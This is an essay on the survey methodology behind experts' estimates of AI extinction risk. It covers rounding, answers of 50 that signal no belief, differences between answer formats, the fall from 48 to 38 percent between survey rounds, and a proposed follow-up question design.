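We can also keep all nine people and treat their beliefs as unknown. If each could hold any belief from 0 to 100 percent, the sample's mean lies between 11.3 and 20.3 percent, and its tail share between 36 and 45 percent. Taking their answers literally could make the mean too low or too high, but it could only make the tail share too high, because everyone who wrote 50 already counts towards it.

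On the question with five outcomes, someone who has no idea and splits the total evenly gives each outcome 20 percent. That person is then counted among the 38 percent who appear to see at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### Careless answers

AI Impacts could detect some mistakes on the questions about when AI will reach various milestones. Each answer paired three years with three probabilities. The probability that AI has reached a milestone cannot fall over time, but about 200 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one answer in which it did. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 of 17,793 answers for this reason, or about 3 percent. Some of these respondents had apparently misunderstood the question, rather than answered carelessly, and tried to make the three probabilities add up to 100.

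No such check is possible for the extinction questions, which each ask for a single number. Grace and colleagues removed only two answers to those questions, both outside the 0 to 100 range, so a random number within that range would have stayed in the results.

Suppose, somewhat pessimistically, that five of the 100 people in the invented sample answered at random, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. Their answers would average 50, and about nine in ten would be 10 or higher. Without them, the mean would be 14 percent instead of 15.8, and the share of answers at 10 percent or more would be 43 percent instead of 45. The table shows how many of the answers at or above each threshold would come from these five people.

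| Threshold | People at or above it | Expected number who answered at random | Portion of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 | 4.8 | 8% |
| 10% | 45 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 20% | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| 50% | 15 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |

Random answers matter most where sincere ones are rare. They hardly change the number of people who seem somewhat worried, but they could make up a good part of the small group who seem almost certain of catastrophe. Careless answers in a real survey would not be spread as evenly as random ones, and people in a hurry may well choose 0, 10 or 50.

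### Combining the errors

The errors can add up. The next table starts with the original sample and makes three corrections in turn, using the assumptions above.

| Correction | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 45% |
| Remove six uninformative 50s | 13.6% | 41% |
| Also remove five random answers | 11.6% | 39% |
| Also count nine of the people who wrote 10 as below 10 | 11.5% | 29% |

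The last step has the largest effect on the share at 10 percent or more and almost none on the mean. Because all three corrections lower the figures, the final ones are closer to a low estimate than to a best guess. People with no idea also write low numbers, and removing them would raise both figures. Even after all three corrections, nearly three in ten of the remaining people would put the chance at 10 percent or more.

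### From 48 to 38 percent

The share of respondents who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell between 2022 and 2023. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fall, which is more than four times its standard error, given samples of 559 and 2,704 people.

Heaping could make a small change of opinion look this large. Suppose ten people in every hundred thought the probability was 8 percent in 2022 and 7 percent in 2023. If they rounded to the nearest 5, they would have written 10 the first time and 5 the second. The share at 10 percent or more would fall by ten points, although the whole group's average belief fell by only 0.1 points.

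The mean answer fell from 14 to 9 percent. If ten in every hundred respondents had changed their answer from 10 to 5 percent, the mean would have fallen by only half a point, and if they had changed it to 0, by one point. Most of the fall must therefore have come from high answers rather than small movements across the threshold, so heaping helps explain why the median stayed the same but not why the mean fell.

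Fewer 50s could explain part of the change. Grace reports that 9 percent of respondents in 2022 gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of 50 percent or more. If all of them had written exactly 50, removing their answers would lower the 2022 mean from 14 to 10.4 percent and the tail share from 48 to 43 percent. The drop in the tail share would be about half of the actual fall, assuming that nobody wrote 50 in 2023.

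The 2023 survey also drew on a wider sample, adding three conferences and a journal to the two conferences covered in 2022. In 2023, 58 percent of the participants had published at one of the original two. If 48 percent of that group had still answered 10 percent or more, the share among everyone else would have to be only 24 percent. Grace and colleagues say the two groups had very similar opinions, which makes such a gap unlikely. But the detailed comparison they publish covers when AI will reach milestones, not how bad its effects will be.

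People were also more likely to leave the 2022 survey early. Only 559 of its 738 respondents (76 percent) answered the question with five outcomes, compared with 97 percent in 2023. If unworried people were more likely to leave, the 2022 share was too high. But it would fall to 38 percent only if no more than about 11 of the 179 missing people would have answered 10 percent or more. Early departures may therefore explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

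The earlier history makes 2022 look like the unusual year. These are the mean probabilities for each outcome, with the 2016 and 2022 figures from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022):

| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 14% | 17% | 18% |
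| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The mean for the extremely bad outcome rose by five points and then fell back to its earlier level. Much of the rise came from very high answers. According to Grace, the share of respondents who answered 50 percent or more rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. If those answers averaged 65 percent, the additional ones added about four of the five points.

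The extinction questions showed no similar fall after 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the mean rose slightly on the general question, from 15.7 to 16.2 percent, and fell from 20.5 to 19.4 percent on the loss-of-control question. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so its mean was imprecise, but the survey would very rarely have shown a rise if the true mean had fallen by five points. The drop from 48 to 38 percent on the question with five outcomes is therefore weak evidence that researchers became less worried about extinction. Answers to that question did change, but the reason may have been a change in who answered or in what they counted as extremely bad.

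### Safer thresholds

The share of researchers at or above a threshold is more reliable when few of them give exactly that answer and few could have crossed the threshold by rounding. The table compares several thresholds in the invented sample.

| Threshold | At least | More than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63% | 45% |
| 10% | 45% | 30% |
| 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 21% |
| 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 15% | 6% |

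For people who round to the nearest 5 or 10, the two columns are also the limits on the share whose beliefs reach the threshold. At a threshold of 15 percent the limits are equal, because rounding moves nobody across it. An answer of 10 means a belief of at most 15, and an answer of 20 means a belief of at least 15. In a real survey some people would answer exactly 15, and their beliefs could be on either side. But 15 is usually a less common answer than 10, so the uncertainty would be smaller than at a threshold of 10 percent.

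A threshold of 7 percent also avoids the confusion between "at least" and "more than", because few people write 7. In the sample, 45 percent of people gave an answer above 7, the same share that gave an answer of at least 10. "Above 7" describes their beliefs more accurately, since people who round to the nearest 5 write 10 for beliefs as low as 7.5. But it doesn't account for people who round to the nearest 10, who may write 10 for a belief of 6.

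The threshold of 50 percent is particularly poor. It falls on a heap of answers, many of which may come from people with no belief at all, and random answers make up a larger share of the group above it than at lower thresholds. Lowering it to 40 solves the rounding problem but still counts everyone who wrote 50 to mean "I don't know". Counting only answers above 50 excludes those people, but also excludes anyone who sincerely believes the chance is exactly 50 percent.

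Publishing a second threshold shows whether most people in the tail are near its lower end. In 2023, 38 percent of respondents to the five-outcome question gave the worst outcome at least 10 percent, but Grace and colleagues report that only about one in ten gave it 25 percent or more. So nearly three quarters of the tail answered between 10 and 25 percent, a range that includes both the heap at 10 and the equal share of 20 for each outcome.

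Researchers who want to keep the 10 percent threshold can publish the tail share along with the number of people who answered exactly 10. Readers could then also work out the share above 10 percent, and changes from one survey to the next would be easier to interpret. A small shift in beliefs might be enough to explain a ten-point fall in the tail share if the fall came from fewer people answering 10, but not if the number of 10s stayed the same and higher answers became rarer.

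## Which question formats reduce the problem?

Asking people what they meant by their number after they give it is the most informative remedy, because it leaves the original answer unchanged. Changing the answer format can reduce the number of 50% answers or let people express very small probabilities, but it may also push answers up or down. Most of the evidence comes from questions about health, so we can only guess how well these remedies would work for questions about extinction.

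### A line instead of a blank

In the 1999 experiments, the peak at 50 appeared only when people had to come up with their own number. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, took this further in an online survey of a nationally representative Dutch sample. Participants judged their chances of dying, catching flu and experiencing other health events. Chance decided which of three formats they used:

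- a blank for any number from 0 to 100
- a line from 0 to 100 percent
- the same line with a magnifier that appeared after a click

Both lines produced fewer 50s than the blank did, and fewer 0s and 100s. The reduction was largest among people with weak number skills, so AI researchers' answers would probably change less.

Fewer round answers are an improvement only if the new answers are closer to what people believe. Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested this by checking whether the stated probabilities correlated with health behaviour and outcomes. They did in all three formats, and where the formats differed, the correlations seemed slightly stronger for answers given on a line. If many people who answered 50 had well-founded beliefs that a line could elicit, we might expect a larger gain. Participants rated the survey most highly when it used the plain line, whether or not they were good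 with numbers.

Some of the reduction in 50s may come from accidental slider errors. *Touching beliefs*, a comparison of touchscreen sliders with a method that uses beans to express a probability, points out that someone aiming for 50 may stop the slider at 49 by mistake. The researchers therefore treated slider answers within 2.5 points of 50 as 50s. An analyst who counted only exact 50s would miss people who had no idea but landed on 49.

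When people answer by marking a point on a line on a screen, slips matter more near zero. If the line is 500 pixels long, 1 percent is 5 pixels from the end and 0.1 percent is half a pixel. A slip of 5 pixels hardly affects an answer of 50 percent, but it turns 1 percent into 0 or 2 percent. Showing people the number they chose and letting them retype it would solve this.

Sliders can also lower response rates. *Evidence‐Based Survey Design* (2018) reports that many studies advise against them for this reason and because people have trouble operating them. Another drawback is that people's answers are less consistent with each other. The probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 100 percent, and *Format dependent probabilities* reports that estimates on rating scales meet this requirement less well than numbers people produce themselves. That would make it harder to detect uninformative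 answers by looking for contradictions, as Gouret did.

### Counting cases

Another way to avoid answers of 50% is to ask how many cases out of a known number will turn out a certain way. Schlag and Tremewan (2020), in *Simple Belief Elicitation*, tried this with 168 people who played a game with a partner. Each player chose between a certain €2 and an option that paid €3 if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise.

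Half of the participants then guessed how many of 20 other players had chosen B, and won €2 if they were right. The rest stated the chance that a randomly selected player had chosen B, and were paid under a scheme designed to reward honest answers. Only 5 percent of the first group answered exactly 10 out of 20, while 27 percent of the second group answered exactly 50 percent. The first group also took about a third as long, averaging 56 seconds compared with 162.

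The payment scheme probably explains part of this difference, because people found it harder to understand. Among people who had to use it, 45 percent of those who failed every question on a short reasoning test answered 50, compared with 22 percent of the others. Counting cases did not make the answers detectably more accurate. On average, both groups were about 25 percentage points away from the true share.

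For extinction, there are no 20 real cases for respondents to count. A survey could instead ask them to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and say in how many AI causes extinction, which would at least let them express 1 in 1,000 as a whole number. But the experiment concerned real players whose choices the participants could picture, so its results are weak evidence that imaginary worlds would have the same effect.

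### Magnifying the range below 1 percent

A magnifier scale is a line from 0 to 100 percent with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part from 0 to 1 percent. Inside the glass the scale is logarithmic, so the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is as long as the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

In an early test, 207 people estimated the chances of six events on the magnifier scale, on two ordinary lines and in the 1-in-X format. About half were veterans and their relatives, and the rest were university staff and students. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale, which is much closer to the truth because sextuplets are extremely rare. The magnifier scale did not change estimates for common events, such as catching a cold in the next year.

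The researchers also asked people to rank the six events by likelihood, and compared that ranking with the order of their estimates. The correlation was 0.72 for the magnifier scale, about the same as for the ordinary lines. When people repeated the task about two weeks later, the correlation between their old and new answers was 0.55 for the magnifier scale, again about the same as for the ordinary lines. The 1-in-X format did worse than the other scales on every measure, and people found it very difficult to use.

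Ranking is a limited test of accuracy, because estimates that are all a thousand times too high can still be in the right order. That is why people could give much smaller numbers on the magnifier scale without ranking the events any better. Only a comparison with known frequencies, as with the sextuplets, can show which numbers are more accurate.

Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) obtained a less favourable result in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, which tested whether the magnifier lowers estimates for unlikely events without affecting those for likely ones. In their first study, 463 undergraduates used either the magnifier or a standard scale, and some also received figures for the actual risks. Among students without those figures, the magnifier lowered estimates for both likely and unlikely events.

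Those students were in the same position as respondents to an extinction survey, who cannot be told the actual risk. If the median fell from 5 to 1 percent after a survey switched to a magnifier scale, some respondents might be reporting a belief that had been hard to state on the old scale. Others might be giving lower numbers because so much of the new scale is set aside for very small probabilities.

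### What a list of options suggests

Lists of options have the same problem. One survey asked AI risk researchers which of 33 probabilities, from 0.0001 to 100 percent, was closest to their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. A critic, who had run a similar survey that asked for a probability without listing options, counted fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90, and argued that such a list suggests to respondents that low answers are normal. The low options also came first, and the critic had to scroll through three pages to reach 65 or 80 percent, but doubted that the order mattered much.

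A respondent who had no idea and picked one of the 33 options at random would have a 42 percent chance of choosing a number below 10 percent, and the average pick would be 33 percent. With a random point on a line from 0 to 100, that chance would be only 10 percent, and the average would be 50. Real people don't choose at random, but they may well look for the middle of whatever they see, and the middle option on this list is 20 percent.

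The list includes every whole number from 1 to 9, so a person who believes 7 percent has less reason to round to 5 or 10. The options below 1 percent show respondents that they can give very small answers. However, the list has no 0, so researchers can't distinguish people who think a catastrophe is impossible from those who think it is extremely unlikely.

Any list of options, even a symmetrical one, affects which answers seem reasonable. If this list were symmetrical, with fourteen options above 90 percent, it would have 45 options and would suggest that near-certain catastrophe is as ordinary an answer as near-certain safety.

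Reference examples have a similar drawback, since some people in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey simply chose the lowest probability listed. Surveys can limit this effect by showing lists and examples only after people give a first answer, as the swine flu survey did.

### Asking whether the number was exact

In the dementia study, Giustinelli and colleagues also asked their follow-up questions after the first answer. They asked the 1,255 participants whether their number was exact and, if not, asked for an exact number or a range. The table shows the replies as percentages of each group.

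| Final response | Everyone | First answered 0 | First answered 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the first number was exact | 34.8 | 73.3 | 27.9 |
| Had rounded, then gave a single number | 14.3 | 8.3 | 23.6 |
| Gave a range | 46.5 | 15.5 | 47.6 |

The few remaining people gave no usable reply. The "everyone" column also includes people who gave a range straight away or first said they did not know.

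People who had answered 50 were hardly more likely than average to give a range, and their ranges were no wider than other people's. Fewer than 2 percent of people gave a range covering the whole scale. Giustinelli and colleagues see this as evidence that a 50 does not usually express extreme uncertainty. The results do suggest that people who answer 50 can often say something more definite. But 28 percent called their 50 exact, and some of them may have meant only that they had no evidence either way.

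Nearly three quarters of the people who had answered 0 said that their answer was exact. In the swine flu survey, some people moved away from 0 once they saw options below 1 percent. The difference may be partly due to the question. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 could easily call 0 exact if nobody has mentioned numbers smaller than 1 percent, so asking whether a 0 is exact can't replace offering finer options.

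The median range was 20 percentage points wide, twice the 10-point interval covered by an answer rounded to the nearest 10. At least a tenth of the ranges were 10 points wide or less, and at least a tenth were 80 points or more. Ranges around a low extinction estimate would probably span fewer points, but the top of a range from 0.1 to 10 percent is still 100 times the bottom.

### First answers outside the later range

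Of the 442 people who gave a number and later a range, 31 percent gave a range that excluded their first number, in most cases by more than 5 points. Giustinelli and colleagues treat the later answer as the true belief because people had thought about it longer. That is a sensible working assumption, but someone who says 30 and then "between 40 and 60" may not have a stable belief.

Another 78 people gave a range without being asked, and the interviewer then asked them for a single number. Over 90 percent chose one inside their range. Perhaps it is easier to give consistent answers when the range comes first, but people who volunteer a range may also be clearer about their own uncertainty. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether they ask for the range or the single number first.

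More educated people in the study were less likely to have rounded a precise belief, but more likely to hold an imprecise one. If this is also true of AI researchers, correcting for rounding would miss much of what makes their answers inexact, and asking them for a range would be more useful.

The main drawback of the follow-ups is that they take time. Based on a rough calculation from the published shares, they added about one and a half questions per person for each probability. That is manageable for one extinction question, but not for a survey with dozens of probability questions.

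A format that collects the range in one step would be shorter. In *Capturing richer information*, people answered by drawing an ellipse along a scale, with its width showing the range. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the format 4.18 for ease of use and 4.53 for overall liking. They rated only the ellipse, so these results don't show that people prefer it to typing a number. An ellipse on an ordinary line would also be hard to place accurately below 1 percent.

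### A question for AI researchers

The following version would suit a future round of the AI Impacts survey. All the additions come after the first answer, so they cannot affect it.

1. "What is the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species?" A random half of respondents type a number into a blank, as in earlier rounds. The other half use a line from 0 to 100 percent and can correct the number it displays.
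2. "Which best describes your answer?" The options are "an exact number", "a rounded or approximate number" and "I don't know the chances".
3. Anyone who did not choose "an exact number" then sees: "What range of probabilities seems reasonable to you? Between __ and __ percent." They may also reply that they can't give a range. The question includes no sample ranges, since those could influence the answer.
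4. Everyone whose first answer was 10 percent or less then sees: "Which of these contains your best estimate?" The options, written both as percentages and as odds, are:
   - exactly 0
   - above 0 but below 1 in 1 million
   - from 1 in 1 million to just under 1 in 10,000
   - from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 100
   - from 1 to just under 2.5 percent
   - from 2.5 to 7.5 percent
   - above 7.5 percent

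The first part would show how many 50s depend on the format. If 10 percent of people wrote 50 in the blank but only 6 percent chose a number close to 50 on the line, about four in ten of the written 50s would be due to the blank. The written answers would still give a median and mean comparable with earlier rounds.

The other parts would show what the first answers meant. Here are four invented respondents:

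| | First answer | Description | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | 5% | Exact | Not asked | 2.5 to 7.5% |
| Lena | 5% | Approximate | 1 to 20% | 2.5 to 7.5% |
| Marta | 5% | Approximate | 0 to 5% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Nadia | 50% | Doesn't know | 0 to 100% | Not asked |

Without the follow-ups, Karim, Lena and Marta's answers of 5 percent look identical. Karim means what he wrote. Lena's best estimate is also around 5 percent, but her range extends past 10, so an analyst should not be too sure that she belongs below 10 percent. Marta uses "5 percent" to mean "almost certainly not", as critics argue some respondents do. Nadia's 50 is uninformative, but instead of deleting her answer, an analyst could calculate the results twice, with her belief set to 0 and then to 100.

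In the invented sample of 100 answers, 18 percent were a 5. If the same share of 1,321 respondents wrote 5, about 240 people would be in the position of Karim, Lena or Marta. That would be enough to estimate the share who are like Marta to within about 6 percentage points.

The list in the fourth part could lead people to choose tiny probabilities, since four of its seven options are below 1 percent. To measure this, a random half of respondents could see a shorter list that combines those four into "below 1 percent". People with firm beliefs should choose something below 1 percent equally often with either list. If 40 percent of respondents did so with the long list and only 20 percent with the short one, the way the list divides the options would account for much of the apparent belief in tiny risks.

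The fourth part may also miss some people like Marta. Having just written 5 percent, she may choose the 2.5 to 7.5 percent range to avoid contradicting herself. Many tiny best estimates on the short list would therefore be strong evidence for the critics, while finding only a few would be somewhat weaker evidence against them.
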